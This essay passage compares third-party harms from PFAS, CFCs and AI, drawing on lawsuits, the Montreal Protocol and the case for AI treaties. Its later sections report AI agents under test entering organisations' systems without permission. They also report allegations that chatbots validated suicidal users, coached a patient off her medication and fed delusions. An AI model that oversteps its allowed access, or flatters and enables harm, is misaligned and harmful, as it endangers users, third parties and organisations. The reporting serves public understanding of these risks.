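A person can have traces of PFAS in their blood without being ill. The C8 study's participants had drunk from some of the most contaminated water supplies in the country, so it is hard to say how far the panel's findings apply to people with ordinary exposure. But a small increase in risk for hundreds of millions of people could still make more people ill than a large increase for 70,000, and nobody could identify which people had become ill because of PFAS.

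### *Hardwick v. 3M*

In 2018 Bilott and his colleagues tried to do for the whole country what they had done for the valley. Their client, Kevin Hardwick, had been a firefighter for more than 40 years and had used foam that contained PFAS. A test found five PFAS in his blood, but he wasn't ill. He asked for a new science panel to study what PFAS do to people, with findings that would bind both sides, and did not seek money for an illness.

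Hardwick sued ten companies, including 3M and DuPont, on behalf of nearly everyone in the United States. To belong to the class, a person needed only 0.05 parts per trillion of PFOA in their blood and the same amount of one other PFAS. Both sides agreed that every US resident has that much, although an expert for the companies said no test could detect so little. The trial court narrowed the class to 11.8 million people in Ohio.

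In November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed. "Seldom is so ambitious a case filed on so slight a basis," Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote in the opinion (Justia, *Hardwick v. 3M Co*, 2023). To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs "standing", which means an injury that he can trace to the defendant and that the court can remedy. Kethledge considered only whether Hardwick could trace his injury. Hardwick had to show that each of the ten companies had probably put at least one of the five compounds in his blood. But he did not know who had made the foam, and he had not alleged that any of the ten companies made any of the five compounds.

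The ruling was narrow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a pro-business legal group, noted that the court left open several larger disputes about such class actions. Hardwick also weakened his own case by accusing "Defendants" collectively of nearly everything in his complaint. A firefighter with records of the foam his station bought might get further.

The Tennants could find the source of their pollution by following a creek uphill, but it is hard to see how an ordinary resident of Ohio could trace the PFAS in her body to a particular company. It might have come from a raincoat, a hamburger wrapper, a river or all three, and the molecules don't show who made them. When many companies have exposed everyone, each can say that the plaintiff's share probably came from another company, and she may have no one she can sue. A polluter is then safest from lawsuits where its product has spread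 the furthest and mixed with other companies' products.

Governments can sometimes sue where individuals can't. In May 2025 3M announced that it had resolved PFAS claims by the state of New Jersey.

### Prison sentences in Italy

No American court sent anyone to prison over Washington Works. Italian prosecutors, however, brought criminal charges against former managers of Miteni, a factory in Trissino, near Vicenza. It had made PFAS for about 50 years and contaminated one of Europe's largest aquifers, exposing about 350,000 people in three provinces. On 26 June 2025, after 134 hearings, a court in Vicenza convicted 11 of 15 former managers and sentenced them to a total of 141 years in prison. The offences included intentional environmental disaster and poisoning the water (Plotino, 2026, *Pfas, gli ex dirigenti Miteni ricorrono in Appello dopo le condanne*).

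According to the summary in Il Fatto Alimentare's *PFAS*, the judges found that Miteni had known since at least 2009 that it was polluting a local stream and had not acted because of the cost. Shapira and Zingales suspect that DuPont reasoned similarly in 1984. The judges also held that environmental law forbids releasing significant, measurable amounts of a substance into places where it didn't exist before, even if no rule sets a limit for it. This principle is nearly the opposite of the American presumption that old chemicals were safe, and is close to what Yandell Henderson asked for in 1925.

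The judgment isn't final because all eleven managers are appealing, according to Verona Oggi's *Processo Pfas, i manager Miteni condannati ricorrono in appello*. Compensation has been small so far. By September 2026, Mitsubishi, which had owned the factory until 2009, and the group that bought it for one euro had paid a local water company the €515,000 that the court awarded. The water company had spent over €37 million on filters, new connections and testing, according to TViWeb's *PFAS, saldata la provvisionale riconosciuta ad Acque del Chiampo nel processo Miteni* (2026).

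Telenuovo's *Class action per il risarcimento da Pfas e per la bonifica* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two Italian medical associations announced a class action seeking compensation for everyone exposed and a clean-up of the site. Unlike Hardwick, these residents can name one factory as the source. A second prosecution is under way in north-west Italy. Gaita (2026), in *Pfas Spinetta Marengo*, reports that a judge sent two former managers of the chemical company Solvay to trial for negligent environmental disaster, with the first hearing due on 16 November 2026.

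### How the limits fell

Officials have also become much stricter about PFOA in drinking water. The first four levels below come from EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* and applied only around Washington Works, where DuPont had to supply clean water or treatment to people whose water exceeded them. The last level is a national limit.

| Year | PFOA in drinking water, parts per trillion |
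|---|---|
| 2002 | 150,000 |
| 2006 | 500 |
| 2009 | 400 |
| 2017 | 70 |
| 2024 | 4 |

A state-appointed team set the 2002 level at 150 ppb, which was 150 times the guideline of 1 ppb (1,000 parts per trillion) that DuPont had set for itself. Families whose water contained 100 times DuPont's guideline would not have qualified for help. In 2006, with more evidence, the EPA cut the level to 0.5 ppb. People had been drinking the water for the four years in between, when it was no less dangerous.

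In 2024 the EPA also classified PFOA as a hazardous substance under the federal clean-up law, which makes it easier to sue polluters for the cost of removing it. Neither measure does much about the thousands of other PFAS. Congress has strengthened the 1976 law, but Shapira and Zingales still consider it less precautionary than the European Union's. But European proposals to restrict widely used chemicals tend to fail after heavy lobbying by industry, and Miteni polluted the Veneto for decades inside the EU.

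Regulating one compound at a time also leaves companies free to switch to related ones. Both DuPont and Miteni replaced PFOA with newer PFAS. Chemists expect GenX, one of these replacements, to persist for less time than PFOA, but its long-term effects on human health are still unsettled.

### The neighbours and everyone else

People near Washington Works did not choose to drink PFOA, and until the early 2000s they had almost no way to find out that they were drinking it. Once they knew, those who could afford it could buy bottled water, or move if they found a buyer for a house with contaminated water. Some of them earned wages at the plant, including the employees who filled sample bottles at their own taps. The Tennants got a settlement after losing their herd.

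For most other people, the line between users and third parties is less clear. Someone who has never bought a non-stick pan has probably still eaten from packaging that contains PFAS, or relied on a phone, a battery or a medical device that does. These products are useful, and a few would be hard to replace. But people could not weigh the benefits against the risk while the companies kept their evidence to themselves, and even those who now know about PFAS can do little to avoid them. A careful shopper can reduce her intake, but she can't remove the PFAS already in her blood or move somewhere free of them.

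The pollution spreads to other countries even if no one sells the product there. It also reaches the next generation, since DuPont's own tests in 1981 found PFOA in umbilical cord blood. DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013, but what it had already released will still be in the environment when today's newborns have children.

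## Chlorofluorocarbons: a worldwide risk stopped by treaty

DuPont also made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that last in the air for decades. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and the gases leaked out and thinned the ozone layer, which shields everyone on Earth from ultraviolet light. People who had never owned a refrigerator faced the danger too, and scientists predicted that most of the harm would come decades later. Governments stopped production before most of that harm happened, which they did not do with lead or PFAS.

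CFCs began as a safety improvement. Early refrigerators used toxic gases, and leaks killed several people in their beds, according to a history of CFCs from Duke University. In 1928 a team under Thomas Midgley, who had also developed leaded gasoline, found a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, which DuPont sold as Freon.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

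Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen, which doesn't block the same ultraviolet light, and frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in June 1974. They calculated that CFCs could stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and might reach 10 to 30 times their concentration at the time. If a gas has an average lifetime of T years, the share still in the air 50 years after emissions stop is e^(−50/T), which is 29% for a lifetime of 40 years and 72% for 150 years. The damage would therefore continue for decades even if emissions stopped as soon as it was proven.

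Early forecasts of the damage varied. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported that Michael McElroy of Harvard predicted a 10% loss of ozone within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. The US National Research Council later estimated an eventual loss of up to 7%. Time's *Ozone Alert* reported that health officials expected this loss to cause about 200 more cases of malignant melanoma a year in the United States, where the skin cancer already struck 8,400 people annually. Even if this 2% increase occurred, no patient could show that CFCs had caused her tumour.

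### DuPont's promise

In 1974 a DuPont vice president told Congress that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". Multinational Monitor (1990) compares this with General Motors' assurances about leaded gasoline half a century earlier. But in June 1975, DuPont promised in a New York Times advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

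DuPont's chairman didn't seem to expect that the company would have to keep its promise. *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, cites a trade magazine that quoted him two weeks later calling the theory "a science fiction tale". The promise also let DuPont decide which evidence was reputable.

Johnson Wax, a large maker of spray cans, gave up CFCs in June 1975, and Oregon banned them in aerosols that month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal officials were slower. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's petition for a ban because it found the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone but recommended postponing regulation. A month later, two federal agencies proposed phasing out CFCs in spray cans anyway, and a ban on most such uses followed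 in 1978. Other propellants were cheap and easy to find, but CFCs remained in use in refrigerators and air conditioners.

DuPont later explained in a position statement that it had opposed further rules because the theory predicted only gradual ozone loss and research would soon settle the question. The company therefore thought it could wait "without harm to health or to the environment". It also noted that world production had stopped growing. But much of the CFCs released each year would stay in the air for generations, so waiting added to the amount already there even without growth in production.

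In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning sharply every spring. The lowest level that satellites recorded each year fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Forecasts of gradual loss had missed this "ozone hole" because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter.

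In 1986 DuPont came out in support of an international limit on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the company was pursuing its economic interests, under pressure from the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had already identified promising replacements. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) notes that the patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, so any chemical company could make them. Smith also found that the same managers had stayed in charge as the strategy changed, so the change cannot be explained by the arrival of more ethical leaders.

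DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988, after three US senators reminded its chairman of the promise, he told them that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, almost 13 years after advertising its promise, DuPont called for a total phase-out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company said new findings had convinced it that the recently negotiated treaty was too weak.

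### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments had begun with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut anything. Ronald Reagan, in a message to the Senate published by the Reagan Library (1985), called it a "foundation" for later undertakings. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987, added cuts in steps:

| From | Limit on the main CFCs, compared with 1986 |
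|---|---|
| Mid-1989 | 100% |
| Mid-1993 | 80% |
| Mid-1998 | 50% |

These limits would not have saved the ozone layer, as DuPont admitted six months later. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each country ratifying the change. This took a two-thirds majority that included enough of the largest consumers. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

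Countries might have stayed out of the treaty and taken over the CFC business that members gave up. To prevent this, the treaty barred members from buying CFCs from non-members. It later also barred them from selling CFCs to non-members and from importing non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers.

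Poorer countries had released little of the CFC already in the air, and they wanted refrigerators too. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

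### The world without a treaty

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues published a simulation of the "world avoided", in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and their production grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. The model linked chemistry, sunlight and wind, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change its circulation, which then affected the remaining ozone.

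By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and the ozone there fell to nearly zero. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

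The numbers show how dangerous CFCs were, but they probably overstate the treaty's benefit. Governments would hardly have let production grow for eighty years while sunburn and skin cancer steadily worsened. Without the Montreal Protocol, they would probably have acted later and less consistently, so the treaty's true benefit is the difference between the harm under that weaker response and the harm under the treaty.

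The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the official 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

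The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of unusually strong polar winds. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, quotes Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

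An exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to leak and expected this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that puts the leakage at 3.6% and finds that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The leaks could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. Without that delay, the study's date would be about 2066, while the official forecast is 2040, so the two seem to define recovery differently.

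### Why governments agreed

Governments signed the treaty on the basis of a well-supported prediction, without the proof that Ethyl's Frank Howard had demanded in 1925. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI, lists scientific consensus first among the conditions for the treaty's success, and this is a common explanation. By 1987 scientists did broadly agree that CFCs could destroy ozone, but they had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The best evidence for that came from research flights, whose results were reported two weeks after the signing.

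The industry was also small enough to negotiate with. A few companies in rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to stop selling them.

DuPont could gain from a ban. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* explains that limits on supply would raise CFC prices and push customers towards newer, more profitable chemicals. But the substitutes were not ready for sale in every use by 1987, and Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a race to develop them after governments had signed the treaty. The treaty was easier to accept because substitutes were expected, and it gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

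The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises a fourth explanation, that the treaty was a very good deal for the United States. The EPA estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on the value placed on preventing deaths far in the future, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

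These explanations are more complete together. The cost-benefit estimate explains why the American government wanted a treaty, but not why DuPont stopped fighting one. DuPont's interest in substitutes explains why it changed its position in 1986, but its call for a complete phase-out came only days after new evidence of ozone loss.

### The comparison with AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an international body that would halt most work on advanced AI outside its control. In its account, scientists discovered the danger and the world agreed to switch to safer chemicals. This leaves out the 13 years of argument between the discovery and the treaty. More importantly, the comparison assumes that advanced AI also has a safer substitute.

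Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, meets one of the conditions fairly well. Only a few companies can afford to develop it, and they depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. A treaty could restrict chip sales to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But a finished AI model is easier to copy than a chemical plant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that AI development involves more diverse actors than climate change, moves faster and affects competition more immediately.

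Finding a substitute for AI is a greater difficulty. Families bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and another gas could do that. AI customers often want the same broad abilities that make a system dangerous. Narrower systems could do some tasks, such as reading medical scans, but a government that wants the most capable system for its military will not accept them. OpenAI and Anthropic also have no other large business, whereas DuPont earned 98% of its revenue from products other than CFCs.

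Scientists also disagree much more about catastrophic risk from AI than they did about ozone in 1987. They could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and calculate its effect, but no comparable calculation gives the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Without an agreed estimate of the harm, there is nothing like the EPA's figures to persuade a reluctant government. A country that stopped alone would still face the danger from other countries' AI, so it might gain less than the United States would have gained from cutting its own CFCs.

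It would also be harder to check whether countries were complying with an AI treaty. Scientists can measure CFCs and related gases in the air without relying on anyone's reports. Treaty members are now investigating why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can explain. An AI company can train a model without releasing anything a monitoring station could detect, although large data centres are hard to hide. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites both nuclear arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol, and the arms treaties may be the better guide to inspections.

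The treaty's ability to change over time is probably the most useful feature for AI negotiators to copy. Its first limits were too weak, but members could strengthen them as evidence arrived. They could also correct mistakes. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 members agreed to reduce HFCs too. This flexibility helps only if the first agreement comes early enough and the harm develops slowly enough for people to respond.

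### Who was exposed

Someone who bought hairspray containing chlorofluorocarbons chose the product, but her own can had almost no effect on the ozone layer, and she faced the same risk if she stopped buying it. Nobody could have warned her before 1974. After that, she could read about the danger in a newspaper but could not escape it by moving, though sunscreen and a hat would have helped a little.

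Many people benefited from CFCs, especially from refrigeration, and most users endangered one another roughly as George Fletcher's two pilots do. But people in rich countries used far more of the gases, while people in poor countries faced the risk with much less of the benefit. DuPont's executives faced the risk too, but they earned money from each sale and would be dead before the worst of the predicted harm. Most of the people who would have suffered that harm in the 2060s are young today or not yet born, and they had no say in the Montreal Protocol.

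## Harms from AI so far: to users and to people who never used it

Governments agreed to phase out CFCs mainly because of harm that scientists expected in later decades. Catastrophic harm from AI is also still a prediction, but families have already gone to court over deaths they blame on chatbots. Some of the dead had used the chatbot themselves, while others were killed by someone who had. Most of the families' allegations are still unproven.

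### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began paying for a monthly subscription in January 2025. He took his own life on 11 April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves the company was careless. The parents allege that the chatbot became their son's confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them.

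The *First Amended Complaint* filed by Adam's parents focuses on how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. It then issued new guidelines instructing ChatGPT to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from the list of content ChatGPT had to refuse, though it still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. According to the parents, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation because of it.

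There is a case for the new guidelines, since a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling more alone, and a sympathetic reply might persuade some people to call a crisis line. But a chatbot that keeps talking has to stay safe throughout the conversation, and the parents use OpenAI's own figures to argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, didn't. It scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked it one question at a time, but 73.5% when they held longer conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

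An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went further in court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

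Adults have died too. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents say ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping it and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since withdrawn the model she used. Patients prescribed OxyContin at least had a doctor involved in the decision, even if Purdue had misled that doctor.

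In February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI for joint handling (*Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the families suing, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

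### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company argues that he broke its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he first used it. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

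Tobacco companies argued that Rose Cipollone knew the danger and accepted it, and OpenAI argues that Adam broke the rules. Both defences put the responsibility on the customer. The terms of service are weak evidence for OpenAI's defence, because a teenager or his parents couldn't learn from a ban on asking about self-harm that the product might make him worse. The 100 referrals are better evidence because they appeared during the conversations, but they were information about where to find help. His parents say they needed a different warning, about the risk of emotional dependence on the chatbot, so that they could supervise his use or stop it.

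In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026), a former technology chief at a US consumer protection agency argues that courts should ask what AI executives knew and when, as they did with cigarette makers. Her best evidence is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. In the study, sycophantic chatbots changed people's perceptions and behaviour for the worse, but people preferred them and were more likely to want to use them again. If that holds outside the study, sycophancy resembles nicotine in that it brings customers back and may also harm them.

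The comparison is less convincing on intent. Judge Kessler had decades of internal documents when she ruled that tobacco companies had designed cigarettes to keep smokers addicted. The chatbot plaintiffs have so far relied largely on public guidelines, press reports and chat logs. ChatGPT is also much more useful than a cigarette. OpenAI says that over 300 million people ask it about health and wellness every week, and some of them probably get good advice they couldn't otherwise afford.

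Still, these are recognisably consumer-product cases. The users chose the product and got something from it, but many were young or ill, and they knew less than the company about how it could fail. Closing a chatbot window is easier than giving up nicotine, although the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent on it.

### People killed by someone who had used a chatbot

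Meyer also wants companies to notify everyone who has used a badly sycophantic model. Such a notice might have helped Adam Raine's parents, but it would not have reached Tiru Chabba, who was at work when he died.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University. Chabba, a 45-year-old father of two, was visiting as a vendor, and Robert Morales was the university's dining director, according to CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*. Reports of the number wounded range from five to seven. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty.

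Chabba's family sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that Ikner exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the attack (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed her own suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and sued the company over ChatGPT's design.

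OpenAI says that the chatbot gave factual replies, that the same information was widely available to the public, and that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". If Ikner could have found everything he needed with a search engine, ChatGPT may have made little difference to his planning. But that would not fully answer the family, who say the chatbot also accepted his view of the world and kept him engaged. The Raines make much the same complaint. If both families are right, a design that kept users talking endangered both the users and people they might attack.

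OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Amy Willbanks, a lawyer for the Chabba family, says that a person who read those messages would have alerted someone (WFSU, *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit naming gunman and OpenAI*, 2026).

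In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had already flagged the shooter's account internally, but the company did not contact the authorities. Altman apologised to the town in April, and seven families sued him and the company that month.

It's harder to say when a company should call the police about a user. OpenAI says human reviewers already check flagged accounts to decide whether to notify the authorities. It reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, so a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each week would give reviewers 120,000 innocent people's conversations to read. These reviews protect third parties but reduce users' privacy, so users' interests may conflict with other people's.

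### A son and his mother

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit by Adams's estate was the first to link a chatbot to the killing of someone other than the user, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case*.

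If the lawyers are right, the same conversations led to both deaths, but only Soelberg took part in them. OpenAI could say that he misused the product, as it said of Adam Raine, but it could hardly say that of Adams. Soelberg could also, in principle, have closed his account. Adams could have protected herself only by recognising how dangerous her son had become, and her estate says that ChatGPT was making him worse.

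The courts have not separated the two claims this way. Judge Murphy grouped the Adams suit with the coordinated cases, most of which concern users. The lawyers who requested coordination had said their own cases involved "consumers injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT. Adam Raine's father and the bank that acts for Adams's estate both opposed joining the coordinated cases. Soelberg's suit is in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

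Another woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. She reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to her complaint as described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. In April 2026, days after she sued, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended for the time being (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Although she knew about the risk, she needed a court to reduce it because she did not control the account.

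Some third-party claims may turn out to be weak. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

### Sexual images made without consent

AI can also produce sexualized images of people who have never used it. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn photographs of local girls into fake nudes and passed them around. A youth court put 15 of the children on probation the following year. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

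This is close to a pure third-party harm, because the person in the picture gains nothing. The user needs only a photograph of her, and even if she tries to keep every picture of herself off the internet, a classmate with a phone could take one. Unlike a child who breathed leaded exhaust, she can often discover what happened to her, and sometimes who did it, but by then other people may have copies of the picture.

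### Organisations that AI agents entered

In the lawsuits and the image cases, a person used a product and someone got hurt. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, also entered organisations' computer systems without permission. In the cases at Hugging Face and those that Anthropic disclosed, developers were testing the agents, and nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

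| Affected | When it happened | When they or the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | The company announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June 2026 | The government heard about it in September |

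Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers and profits from the industry. But it had not agreed to let another company's AI agents attack it, and for several days after discovering the break-in, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the incident in August.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australians can't switch to a more careful competitor. The government learned of the access about three months late. Private individuals can be affected too. An August report from the UK AI Security Institute describes an incident involving an open-source maintainer, someone who looks after software that anyone can use for free.

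The developers often had the best record of what their agents had done, so the people affected depended partly on them to find out. DuPont's neighbours were in a similar position, but they waited about 17 years and got the information through a lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI published their information within months, which is an improvement, but the affected organisations still had no chance to refuse the risk beforehand.

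### How many people use AI

With a world population of about 8.3 billion, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT gives:

1.2 billion ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.14, or about one person in seven

About as many people use ChatGPT as use tobacco, but ChatGPT has grown very quickly. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users in August 2025, about 68 million of them in the United States, according to a brief that plaintiffs' lawyers filed in San Francisco Superior Court. That was about one in 12 people worldwide and one in five Americans.

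The number of people who use any AI product must be higher than OpenAI's weekly count, because many people use Google's, Meta's or a Chinese company's chatbot instead, and others use AI only every month or so. But some people may be counted twice because they have two accounts. Even if the true total were twice OpenAI's figure, about seven in ten people would still not be users. If growth continues, non-users could stop being the majority within a few years, but a person who signs up for help with a recipe doesn't agree, by doing so, to an agent entering her health insurer's computers.

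Non-users can't individually opt out of that kind of exposure. Tamlyn Hunt, a researcher who lives in Hawaii, tried to opt out on behalf of his whole state. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he describes asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. Even a court order in his favour would have protected Hawaii from only some risks, because an AI agent running in a California data centre can reach a computer in Honolulu.

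### Workers whose employers impose AI

The one-in-seven estimate also counts some people who didn't choose to use AI. Suppose an insurance company tells its claims clerks to use an AI system for every letter. A clerk there counts as a user, but her employer chose the system and keeps most of the savings. If the system invents a fact and a customer complains, she may get the blame.

She can resign, as the flight attendants who breathed passengers' smoke could, but how much that helps her depends on what other employers do. If half the insurers in town work without AI, she has a real alternative, but if all of them adopt it, she is more like a driver in the 1930s who wanted gasoline without lead. Someone who took the job knowing it involved AI had more choice about working with it than someone who had been there for 20 years when the system arrived.

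So a worker in this position should count as a user but, in most cases, not as someone who chose the risk. She may still benefit, for instance if the system takes over the dullest part of her job. A colleague who loses his job because of the system is a third party if he never used it.

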